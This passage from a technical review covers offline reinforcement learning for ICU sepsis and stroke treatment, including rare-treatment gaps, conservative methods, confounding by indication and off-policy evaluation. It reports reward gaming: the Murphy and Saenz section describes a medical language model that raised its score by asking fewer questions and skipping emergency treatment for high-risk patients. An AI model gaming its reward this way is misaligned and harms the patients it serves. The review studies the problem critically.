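Jeter and colleagues argued that a policy can "game the system" by differing from clinicians in hard cases. The method used to estimate the policy's value gives almost no weight to patients who were treated differently from what the policy recommends, so their deaths hardly lower the estimate. Jeter's group also noted that in the original AI Clinician paper, a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the clinicians.

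Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient's result from a different model, trained on a different group of patients, is not evidence about the AI Clinician. The patient's own clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances that the chart didn't explain. Komorowski and colleagues attributed the high score for giving no drugs to the estimation method, which scores that policy using only the patients who received none, who were the healthiest. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment.

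Their objections to the single example are fair, but the count is less reassuring than they suggest. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. An average state contained about 255 blocks, and 5 per cent of that is about 13.

Komorowski and colleagues also argued that a system biased towards doing nothing would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor on average than clinicians gave. But that average covers all patients, and most of the recommended doses were low. Recommending small doses for many moderately ill patients could raise the average even if the doses for the sickest patients were too low. Comparing recommended and actual doses at each level of severity would address the criticism more directly.

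### Changing one measurement at a time

Clinicians can look for such errors without estimating a policy's value. They can change one measurement in a patient's record, leave the rest alone and see whether the recommended dose moves in a sensible direction. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) call this a counterfactual audit. They took test patients from the Boston database, set each patient's lactate to the same value throughout a 24-hour window and averaged the recommended treatment. They did this for 15 lactate levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it.

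One audit examined two models. The first was trained to imitate clinicians, predicting each dose from the patient's condition and earlier doses. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, its recommended treatment fell by about 15 per cent, then partly recovered at extreme levels. The second model was not given earlier doses and was trained to maximise reward, with a penalty on unfamiliar treatments. Its recommended treatment rose steadily with lactate, by about 10 per cent.

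The imitating model did better on the usual measures. Its error in predicting clinicians' doses was about an eighth of the other model's, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

Ren and Liao say the imitating model lowered vasopressor doses as lactate rose, but the test behind this claim combined fluid and vasopressor into one number. In another test, which measured vasopressor alone, they lowered the blood pressure in patients' records, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and lactate. The imitating model raised the dose at about the same rate in both cases, although the combination suggests a much sicker patient. On newer records from the same hospital, it recommended less vasopressor for the combination.

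Ren and Liao attribute the fall in treatment to the withdrawal of vasopressors from dying patients, whom the AI Clinician's developers had excluded. Lactate is often high in these patients, and the records don't label the decisions to withdraw treatment. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing these patients and retraining the model. If they are right, the model copied a pattern in the records, unlike the policies that undertreated the sickest patients, which chose actions that rarely appear in the records.

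The audit may also test the model on patients unlike any in the data. For example, there may be no patients whose lactate is five standard deviations above the mean while their other measurements are unchanged, so the model's output for such a patient may be unreliable. The correct response to high lactate is also debatable, since epinephrine can raise lactate. Clinicians should choose realistic changes that have a clear correct response, such as a fall in blood pressure with a faster heart rate. A policy that fails the audit needs correcting before anyone considers using it, though passing doesn't rule out wrong doses.

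### Moving a policy to a new setting

A treatment that is common in one hospital may be rare in another, so the gaps in the data depend on where and when clinicians made the records. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 study by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues that documented problems with moving sepsis policies from intensive care to emergency care. Emergency records are also far less complete than intensive care records.

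Filling in missing values can hide a gap in the data. Suppose a patient arrives in shock and her lactate result isn't back. If the program fills in the average from its intensive care records, it groups her with patients whose measured lactate was average. It then finds plenty of similar patients and gives a confident recommendation, although her true lactate may be twice as high.

Gaps in the data can also develop over time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that changes in practice can make sepsis models less accurate. If a hospital starts giving vasopressors earlier, its patients will have combinations of blood pressure and vasopressor dose that were rare in the older records.

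Ren and Liao's tests on the newer records provide little evidence about either problem. They conclude that the imitating model's errors grew on these records, but its sensitivity to random changes in creatinine, a measure of kidney function, barely changed when averaged over five training runs (0.060 to 0.062). The records also come from the same Boston hospital.

Before using a policy in a new setting, designers can run it on several hundred recent patients there without showing anyone its advice. For each recommendation, they count how many similar patients in the training records received that treatment, matching only on measurements that staff actually took. If the count is often close to zero, the policy needs local data.

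### Restricting the choice to familiar treatments

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of patients for each treatment. The table shows how many of the 20 rare treatments, each with a true survival rate of 60 per cent, would appear to beat the common treatment's 80 per cent if each had more patients.

| Patients per rare treatment | Chance that a treatment appears better | Expected number out of 20 |
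|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

A minimum of five patients, the AI Clinician's cut-off, would still leave one or two misleading treatments in this state. A minimum of 50 would almost eliminate them, but few combinations of state and treatment in a typical dataset have that many patients.

Designers apply the minimum through an action mask, a list of the treatments that the program may consider in each state. They have to use the mask during training as well as for the final recommendation. Without it in training, the program uses the inflated values of forbidden treatments to calculate the value of earlier steps.

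A mask can also enforce clinical guidelines. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested a filter with four guideline rules on a simulator built from the Boston records. The filter reduced the rate of rule violations from 22.9 to 0.4 per cent and changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions. The low final rate is unsurprising, because the filter enforces the same rules that are used to count violations. Guideline rules also don't close gaps in the data, since they may permit a treatment that only three patients received. When a filter changes a fifth of the decisions, designers need to evaluate the policy and filter together.

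Batch-constrained learning replaces a fixed list with a model of what clinicians usually do. In Fujimoto and colleagues' method, this model generates treatments that clinicians could plausibly have given in the patient's state. The program may adjust these slightly, and then it picks the one with the highest value.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for a fixed set of treatments. It considers only treatments whose estimated frequency exceeds a set fraction of the most common treatment's frequency. If clinicians gave fluid alone to 60 of every 100 patients, norepinephrine alone to 30, both to 9 and neither to 1, a fraction of 0.3 sets the threshold at 18 patients, so the program chooses between fluid alone and norepinephrine alone. In tests on Atari video games, this version beat all the earlier methods, which had done worse than the policy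 that produced the data.

The rule uses proportions, so a treatment that two of only five patients in a state received passes easily. Designers should therefore also require a minimum count. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple form of their method never does worse than the policy behind the data, but only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients.

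### Lowering the value of unfamiliar treatments

Conservative Q-learning keeps every treatment available but reduces the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. The program minimises:

α × (average Q of the treatments it might choose − average Q of the treatments clinicians gave) + ½ × average squared error in Q

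The squared error keeps Q close to what happened to patients. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains, this anchors the values of familiar treatments, so the penalty mostly pushes down the values of unfamiliar ones. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. For a patient's final decision, with a separate value for each treatment, the solution is:

Q(s,a) = observed value − α × (μ(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1)

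Here μ is the probability that the program might choose the treatment, and π_b is the share of patients who received it. Suppose 97 of 100 patients received the common treatment, with an observed value of 60, and three received a rare one and survived, for an observed value of 100. If the program gives both treatments equal weight, μ is 0.5 for each:

| Penalty weight α | Rare treatment | Common treatment |
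|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 84.3 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 61.5 |

With α at 1, the program still ranks the rare treatment above the common one. The ranking switches when α passes about 2.5, so calling a policy "conservative" means little unless its designers also report α and how they chose it.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. Their guarantee accounts for errors from having too few patients, but not for errors in the records themselves, such as the misaligned blood pressures that made norepinephrine look harmful.

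The penalty also depends on the proportion of patients given a treatment, so a treatment given to 3 of 100 patients gets the same penalty as one given to 300 of 10,000, although the evidence from the larger group is far stronger. In the proof, α can shrink as the data grow, but designers usually set a single α for all states, which may be too weak for rare conditions and too strong for common ones.

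Uncertainty bounds take the number of patients into account directly. The program ranks treatments by the lowest survival rate that is plausible given the data, rather than by estimated survival. If all three patients given a rare treatment survive, the lower 95 per cent bound on its true survival rate is only 37 per cent. If 320 of 400 patients given a common treatment survive, the bound is about 76 per cent, so the program ranks the common treatment higher.

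*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that shows clinicians the uncertainty in its dose estimates rather than only ranking the doses. The researchers resampled records from 21,189 intensive care stays many times and recalculated the value of each dose. The system then sorts doses into three groups: accepted, rejected as clearly worse than the best, and unobserved in the data. Clinicians can therefore distinguish a dose the system rejects from one it has no data on.

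However, resampling fails when three patients received a treatment and all happened to survive. The data contain no deaths to resample, so every resample shows 100 per cent survival and the treatment looks certain to work. The system also rejected 69.9 per cent of the treatments clinicians had given, at a stated confidence of 99 per cent. That share may be too high, because the researchers applied a significance test to the resampled values, and running more resamples can make even a trivial difference significant.

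### What caution costs

All these methods also withhold good treatments that clinicians seldom gave. Suppose one of the 20 rare treatments in the first example has a survival rate of 95 per cent. Its three patients will probably all survive, but so will all three patients on about four of the other rare treatments. A program that picks at random among the treatments with no deaths will choose the good one about one time in five, giving an expected survival rate of 67 per cent. Giving everyone the common treatment is better, at 80 per cent, even though it misses a treatment that would save 15 more patients in every 100. Only data on more patients, preferably from a trial, could identify that treatment.

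Restricting a policy to treatments that clinicians already use limits improvement less when clinicians differ in their choices. In the earlier pneumonia example, they split 60 to 40 between fluid and norepinephrine, so a restricted policy could still choose norepinephrine every time and raise the average value from 55.4 to 64.35. If all clinicians had given fluid, the policy would have had to give fluid too and could not have improved on their results.

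The quality of past treatment matters too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained conservative Q-learning on simulated walking robots, using mixtures of expert and random movements. The method performed worse as the share of random movements rose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, who developed the method, had found that it often scored two to five times as high as earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies. These results are compatible because a method can outperform others on poor data and still do worse than it would on good data. Neither study involved patients, so they don't show how much benefit patients lose when a sepsis policy is cautious.

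Gottesman and colleagues accept this drawback. They advise researchers to stay with treatments that clinicians have tried often enough to evaluate, and to aim for a tool that helps clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

### When the reward is at fault

A policy can also score well and provide poor care because its reward is flawed. When researchers test such a policy, it earns the reward its designers estimated, but clinicians find the care unacceptable. A policy that exploits gaps in the data earns less reward than its designers estimated.

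Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied the reward using simulated patients, so the program could try an action and see its true result. They trained a small medical language model to ask about a patient's findings and then choose an action. The score was the usefulness of the final action, minus 0.03 for each question. This table shows the results of training on that score alone, with 60 test cases per task:

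| Task | Average score | Questions per case | Score on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing chest or abdominal pain | 0.251 → 0.285 | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.160 → 0.098 |
| Reviewing prescription refills | 0.318 → 0.431 | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.195 → 0.032 |
| Dosing a blood thinner | −0.022 → −0.012 | 2.8 → 1.4 | 0.396 → 0.627 |

The average score rose in all three tasks while the model asked fewer questions. In the first two, it did worse on high-risk patients. In the dosing task, it scored better on patients at high risk of clots by dosing aggressively, usually after a single question. Aggressive dosing suits these patients but endangers those who are likely to bleed. The high-risk groups had only two, seven and six patients respectively, so these scores illustrate the problem but can't establish how large it is.

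In one of the emergencies, the best possible procedure asked four questions, started emergency treatment and scored 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and scored 0.17. Cutting questions still raised the average score, because losing 0.66 on each of the two emergencies lowers the average over 60 cases by only 0.022, while asking one fewer question in every case raises it by 0.03.

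Careful questioning still earned the highest possible score. Murphy and Saenz calculated that the best diagnostic procedure asks 3.9 questions on average, more than twice as many as the trained model asked. But the model received its score only at the end of each case, so the score didn't show which questions had helped, and asking fewer was an easy way to raise it. The SOFA-lactate reward described earlier has a deeper fault, because a harmful cycle of rising and falling lactate can earn more than steady good health.

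Murphy and Saenz then gave the model extra credit during training for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In diagnosis, the average score rose to 0.313. For 67 per cent of moderate-risk patients, up from 38 per cent with the original reward, at least one of the model's 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible score. The model still asked only 2.1 questions. In the dosing task, too much credit led the model to ask 4.1 questions where about three were enough, and its average score fell to −0.091.

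Extra credit for an action has no effect if the model never tries that action. When the researchers removed all high-risk patients from the worked examples used to prepare the model for diagnosis, it never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30 per cent of those patients, it chose emergency treatment in 21 per cent of its attempts. Even then, further training with the extra credit didn't make it handle emergencies reliably. Designers should therefore check that the examples include enough emergencies before they adjust the reward.

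## Confounding between how sick patients were and how they were treated

Requiring a minimum number of patients per treatment protects a policy from lucky results, but not from unfair comparisons between treatments. Clinicians often choose a treatment because the patient is very ill, and very ill patients are more likely to die whatever they receive. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, calls this problem *confounding by indication*. The reason for a treatment also affects the outcome, so it is hard to separate the effect of the drug from that of the disease.

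### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In this invented example, clinicians give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and to 20 of 100 mildly ill ones:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The drug lowers mortality among both severely ill and less severely ill patients. But 41 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill.

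If the state leaves out severity, the program compares only overall mortality, which was 41 per cent with the drug and 20 per cent without it, and learns never to give the drug. Because of this confounding, it also predicts that mortality will fall from the clinicians' 30.5 per cent (61 deaths among 200 patients) to 20 per cent. If a hospital followed this policy, mortality would instead rise to 35 per cent.

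A researcher who knows each patient's severity can correct the comparison. Half of the patients are severely ill, so treating everyone would give a mortality of 27.5 per cent (the average of 50 and 5), and treating nobody would give 35 per cent (the average of 60 and 10). Weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment she received gives the same answer. A treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients, and a treated mild patient as 1/0.2, or 5. The 100 treated patients then stand for 100 severe and 100 mild ones, of whom 27.5 per cent die.

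This correction needs an accurate measure of severity. Suppose the records contain only a score that assigns 90 per cent of patients to the right group. After adjustment for this score, estimated mortality is 33.8 per cent if everyone gets the drug and 28.0 per cent if nobody does, so the drug still looks harmful.

More data would not remove this confounding. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated studies of patients on ventilators in which a treatment had no effect on survival but sicker patients received it more often. In their milder scenario, 30 per cent of low-risk and 60 per cent of high-risk patients received it. After adjustment for a severity score that predicted death with an AUC of 0.70, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients still found a statistically significant harm.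 With 10,000 patients, the share of studies that falsely found harm rose quickly to 100 per cent as the score got worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around the same wrong answer. An AUC of 0.76 generally prevented these errors, but large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85 in a population where doctors could tell more clearly who would die.

### When each dose changes the next measurement

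In sepsis, a patient's blood pressure at hour 4 partly reflects the norepinephrine she got at hour 0, and it also guides her next dose. This is time-varying confounding, which ordinary adjustment can't correct.

Suppose two groups of 100 patients start out alike, and only one group gets early norepinephrine. At hour 4, 70 patients are stable in the treated group and 40 in the untreated group. From then on, 10 per cent of stable patients and 50 per cent of unstable ones die. Early norepinephrine therefore cuts mortality from 34 to 22 per cent. But researchers who compare only patients in the same condition at hour 4 will find no benefit, because the drug worked by changing that condition. They still need to account for condition at hour 4 to judge a second dose fairly, since clinicians give it mostly to unstable patients.

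*Antihypertensive medications and risk of death and hospitalizations in US hemodialysis patients* describes the same problem in dialysis, where blood pressure and fluid status both guide the choice of drugs and respond to them. It uses a marginal structural model, which applies the weighting above at every decision, based on what clinicians had recorded by then. Action values are another solution, because the value of each hour-0 dose accounts for the hour-4 states it led to. Both solutions fail if the records lack something that influenced both treatment and outcome.

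The error can then grow with every decision. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with a toy example in which treatment does nothing. Half of the patients have a hidden advantage and do well whatever happens, while the other half do badly. Suppose clinicians treat the first half at 59 per cent of decisions and the second half at 41 per cent. Under any policy, 50 per cent of patients do well, but the formula in the example gives very different estimates:

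| Decisions per patient | Estimated to do well if always treated | Estimated to do well if never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 14 | 99% | 1% |

The average AI Clinician record has about 14 decisions. Errors in real records should be less extreme, because later measurements reveal some of the hidden difference between patients. Still, a bias too small to notice at one decision can dominate the estimate for a whole stay.

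### What clinicians know and records omit

Namkoong and colleagues point out that clinicians act on how a patient looks and what she tells them, but this information rarely reaches the record as usable data. The record also omits some illnesses, such as undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy*, a study of patients with cirrhosis who were already on norepinephrine, had no direct measures of blood volume, response to fluid or active bleeding, all of which matter when a doctor chooses between fluid and a vasopressor.

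A missing fact causes confounding only if it is linked to both the treatment and the outcome:

| What the clinician knows | Likely effect on treatment | Link to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is bleeding | More fluid and blood | Higher risk of death |
| There is fluid in her lungs | Less fluid, earlier vasopressor | Higher risk of death |
| She has asked for limits on treatment | No further increase in vasopressor | Higher risk of death |
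| The doctor trained in a unit that starts vasopressors early | Earlier vasopressor | None, apart from the treatment itself |

The doctor's training is not a confounder. Differences in doctors' habits can help researchers, because similar patients then get different treatments for reasons unrelated to their illness.

### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee (2026) investigated whether a learned policy could choose better drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The data came from a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. The policy chose twice, during acute care and at discharge, from six options that combined antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins. The reward depended mainly on the patient's score after three months on the modified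 Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A one-point difference on that scale changed the reward by 0.167.

Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning and estimated its value with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model on the records to predict the value of a fixed policy. The policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the advantage grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This larger advantage is only 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, but many researchers would report it as an improvement.

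Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. A separate model therefore predicted each patient's three-month score without using her treatments, and the new reward counted only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who reaches 3 now earns more than one with a predicted score of 1 who stays at 1. Rhee corrected the deterioration penalty in the same way. These are the policy's estimated advantages over physicians:

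| Penalty for early deterioration | Three-month score as recorded | Score compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| As recorded | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Compared with prediction | Not reported | +0.0025 |

With both corrections, the remaining advantage of 0.0025 was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Among 35,744 patients with one-year results, correcting the score turned an advantage of 0.0133 into a deficit of 0.0004.

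If the prediction uses only facts from before treatment, subtracting it changes a patient's score by the same amount under every policy, so it can't remove a real advantage. The fall therefore suggests that the original estimate was wrong. But Rhee seems to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the table may compare different policies as well as different ways of scoring them. The prediction's inputs are also unclear. Rhee describes all 743 as baseline data, but the set they came from apparently included disability at discharge and length of stay. If the model used these, subtracting its prediction may have removed some of the benefit of the first treatment.

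Simpler methods supported the same conclusion. When Rhee compared patients with and without a statin, correcting the score reduced the apparent benefit by 75 per cent, and by 90 per cent among the 9,900 patients who could plausibly have been prescribed a statin or not. No drug comparison showed significantly fewer repeat ischaemic strokes. In patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that causes clots, anticoagulants appeared to increase repeat strokes of any kind. Rhee attributes this to confounding by indication, since the patients who got anticoagulants had more severe strokes to begin with.

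Rhee also tried to use hospitals' different prescribing habits to make a fairer comparison. This failed because patients at hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants differed on 10 of 28 characteristics.

These results make a large benefit from the policy unlikely, but they don't show how many published gains in other diseases are false. Between the two decisions, 98.3 per cent of the recorded features stayed the same, so the problem was close to a single decision. Sepsis treatment involves repeated doses and responses, so confounding can distort the estimate at more points.

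### What the checks can rule out

A negative control is a comparison in which researchers already know the treatment has no effect. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) advise repeating the analysis with an outcome that the treatment can't change but that shares the original outcome's hidden causes. For example, norepinephrine can't change how many nights a patient spent in hospital in the year before treatment. If patients who got it had spent more nights there even after adjustment, they were probably frailer in ways the adjustment missed.

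This control would not detect a difference in bleeding, because bleeding has little to do with last year's admissions. Finding no effect on the control therefore rules out only the biases that it shares with the real comparison. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* adds that two opposite biases can cancel out, and that a false effect may come from measurement error instead of confounding. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as no effect.

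An E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio (RR) above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the first example, the risk ratio is 41/20, or 2.05, so the E-value is 3.5. A hidden factor could explain the drug's apparent harm if it were 3.5 times as common in treated patients as in untreated ones and multiplied the risk of death by 3.5. Severe illness is four times as common in treated patients (80 against 20 per cent) and multiplies the risk of death by at least six, so it is more than strong enough.

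A large E-value means that a single weak confounder could not fully explain the result. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, set no threshold for "large", because it depends on which factors researchers have already adjusted for. They recommend comparing the E-value with the strength of the measured factors. When several confounders are missing, even a large E-value is weak evidence. In a survey they discuss, only 34 of 87 papers that reported E-values named a specific factor that might be missing.

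E-values also assume that researchers have adjusted properly for the factors they did measure. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.4 for the stroke policy's advantage of 0.0101, even though the confounder Rhee suspected, severity on arrival, was in the records. But this example is weak evidence about E-values in general, because Rhee converted a difference in policy value into a risk ratio with a non-standard formula that depends on the standard error. Three ways of counting the independent results give E-values of 18, 36 and 302 for the same advantage.

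Sensitivity bounds show how far a result could move. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, assume that hidden factors can raise or lower a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If the records suggest an even chance of treatment and Γ is 2, the patient's true chance is between 33 and 67 per cent. Their calculation gives these ranges for the first example when severity is missing:

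| Γ | Mortality if everyone is treated | Mortality if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factors) | 41% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 32–51% | 14–27% |
| 2 | 26–58% | 11–33% |
| 4 | 15–74% | 6–50% |

If Γ is at most 1.5, withholding the drug looks better even in the worst case. From about 1.7, the ranges overlap and we can't tell from the data which option is better. The true Γ in this example is 4, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, compared with even odds overall. The true mortality figures, 27.5 and 35 per cent, both fall within the ranges for Γ = 4.

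Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to choose a policy that should do no worse than a baseline, such as current care, as long as Γ is large enough. They tested the method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent, but in the parallel trial investigators stopped the therapy early because it increased the disease. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the observational data and tested them on the trial data, using blood pressure and an invented benefit of treatment as the outcome.

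When the simulated benefit was moderate, policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious policy did better at some values of Γ. When treatment helped almost everyone, the cautious policy withheld it too often and did worse than the ordinary policy. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) criticises Kallus and Zhou's method for lacking an exact formula for the bounds. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive such formulas in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, but researchers must still choose the limit on hidden confounding.

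For a sequence of decisions, Namkoong and colleagues keep the bounds narrow enough to be useful by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their sepsis simulation, patients' unrecorded illnesses influenced the first decision about antibiotics, and clinicians then relied only on recorded measurements. The true Γ was 5. Their bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder method could show this only up to 1.75. Their Γ compares the odds for two patients with the same record, so it would be 16 in the first example. The assumption is plausible for a first dose of antibiotics but much less so for norepinephrine, which clinicians adjust for hours using what they see at the bedside.

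### Why caution and imitation do not help

Conservative Q-learning penalises rarely given treatments, but in the first example 100 patients got the drug and 100 did not. With equal weight on the two options, the penalty is zero at any strength, so the program still learns to withhold the drug. The apparent gains in the stroke study also came from conservative Q-learning.

A clone is trained to imitate clinicians without using outcomes, so it won't learn to treat the drug as harmful. But without severity in its state, it learns only that clinicians treat half of their patients. If it treats half at random, mortality is 31.3 per cent, slightly higher than the clinicians' 30.5 per cent, because it doesn't direct the drug to the patients who benefit most.

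Researchers still publish learned policies without checking for confounding. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to the records of 3,070 patients. The learned policy used less steroid than clinicians did and had a higher estimated value (1.94 against 1.84). Doctors often reserve steroids for patients whose shock persists despite vasopressors, but the policy's 17 state variables omit lactate and include the vasopressor dose only as part of the SOFA score. Steroids may therefore look harmful because sicker patients receive them, as with the drug in the first example. The study's methods include no negative control, E-value or sensitivity bound.

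The estimated values are also too high for the reward that Zhang and colleagues describe. The final reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 39 per cent of patients died, so it averaged about 0.23. Daily bonuses could add at most 1.05 over seven days, so the clinicians' average total could not exceed about 1.28, well below the estimated 1.84.

### Asking clinicians what is missing

When statistical checks suggest that a factor is missing, clinicians can often identify it. A designer can show them two patients with nearly identical states and different treatments, and ask why the treatments might have differed. The clinicians should then say whether each factor they name would also affect survival, since otherwise it can't be a confounder.

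The designer can look for signs of these factors elsewhere in the records, such as a transfusion order for a patient who was bleeding. In simulations, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that policies learned with such proxies did better than policies that ignored the hidden factor, and that their advantage grew as confounding got stronger. The proxy must date from before the treatment. Otherwise, adjusting for it can hide the treatment's effect, as adjusting for the patients' condition at hour 4 did.

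If there is no proxy, clinicians can help set Γ, as Namkoong and colleagues suggest. The designer might ask them how many of 100 patients with the same readings would get norepinephrine if the doctor heard fluid in their lungs, and how many if she didn't. If the answers are 80 and 50, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so Γ for two patients with the same record is at least 4. The real figure may be higher, because clinicians can't report influences they are unaware of.

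VanderWeele and Mathur warn that if three or four important known confounders are missing from the data, researchers probably can't get a reasonable estimate from it. The hospital would then have to start recording those confounders or run a trial.

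## Estimating a policy's value before any patient receives it

A hospital considering a new treatment policy needs to know how patients would have fared under it, but even records that contain every confounder show only how they fared under their own clinicians. Estimating the new policy's outcomes from those records is called off-policy evaluation. No off-policy evaluation method can detect hidden confounding, or a timing error that affects the training and test records alike.

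The easiest estimate comes from the action values the program learned in training. It is also one of the least reliable, because the program picks treatments for their high values, and some of those values are high by luck. In about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, Rhee found that these values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

### Reweighting patients who received the recommended care

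Importance sampling relies on patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. It counts each of them several times over, to stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. A patient's weight is a product over all her treatment steps:

w = Π π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

Here π_e(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives the treatment the patient received, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians give it. With N patients and a total reward R for each, the new policy's estimated value is (1/N) Σ wR.

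If the policy recommends one treatment in each state, π_e is always 1 or 0, and a patient's weight is zero if clinicians departed from the policy even once. Suppose clinicians chose the recommended treatment half the time at each of ten steps. Only one patient in 1,024 then matches the policy throughout, which is about five in a dataset of 5,000, and each of the five has a weight of 1,024. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is 102.4 if all five survive, which is above the maximum possible value of 100. If one of the five dies, the estimate is 61.4.

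These errors average out over many datasets if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy recommends and the designers know how often. But the estimate from any one dataset can be far off. When Gottesman and colleagues applied unweighted methods to sepsis policies, the estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude.

Designers also have to estimate the clinicians' policy, π_b, and small errors multiply at each step. If they estimate the probability that clinicians would choose the treatment given at each step as 0.4 instead of 0.5, a patient's importance weight after ten steps is 9,537 instead of 1,024.

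Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, so the estimate is Σ wR / Σ w. In the example, this is the plain average of the five matching patients, which is 100 if they all survive and 60 if one dies. The estimate now stays within the range of possible outcomes, but it still depends on five people. It is also biased in small samples. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to her outcome.

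Another variant, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step where that reward arrives. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay, as they might for keeping glucose in range. It doesn't help with a sepsis policy whose only reward is survival, because that reward comes after the last step and is still multiplied by every ratio.

The patients whose treatment matches the learned policy are also unusual. Of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had any weight under that policy. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays match more easily. For example, if each step has a 50% chance of matching, a three-step stay has a 1 in 8 chance of matching throughout, while a 13-step stay has a 1 in 8,192 chance. The estimate therefore provides little information about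 patients who were ill for days. The weighted method also ranked a policy of never treating above all the others, because only the healthiest patients matched it, as in the AI Clinician's evaluation.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many equally weighted patients would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Five patients with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 5. If four have a weight of 1,000 each and the fifth has 8,000, the ESS is 2.1. Researchers should report the ESS beside every weighted estimate, because the size of the test set can be very misleading. If 80 per cent of patients survive, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with an ESS of 500. With an ESS of 25, it is about 16 points, and few treatments in intensive care improve survival by that much.

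Long stays reduce the effective sample size (ESS), as do policies that differ greatly from usual care. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe use the ESS to show how such differences limit what importance sampling can establish about ventilator policies. The ESS can be low even when treatment is short. Rhee's stroke patients had only two decisions each, but the most common drug option was 35 times as common as the rarest, and the ESS was 0.21 per cent, or about 94 of 44,894 patients.

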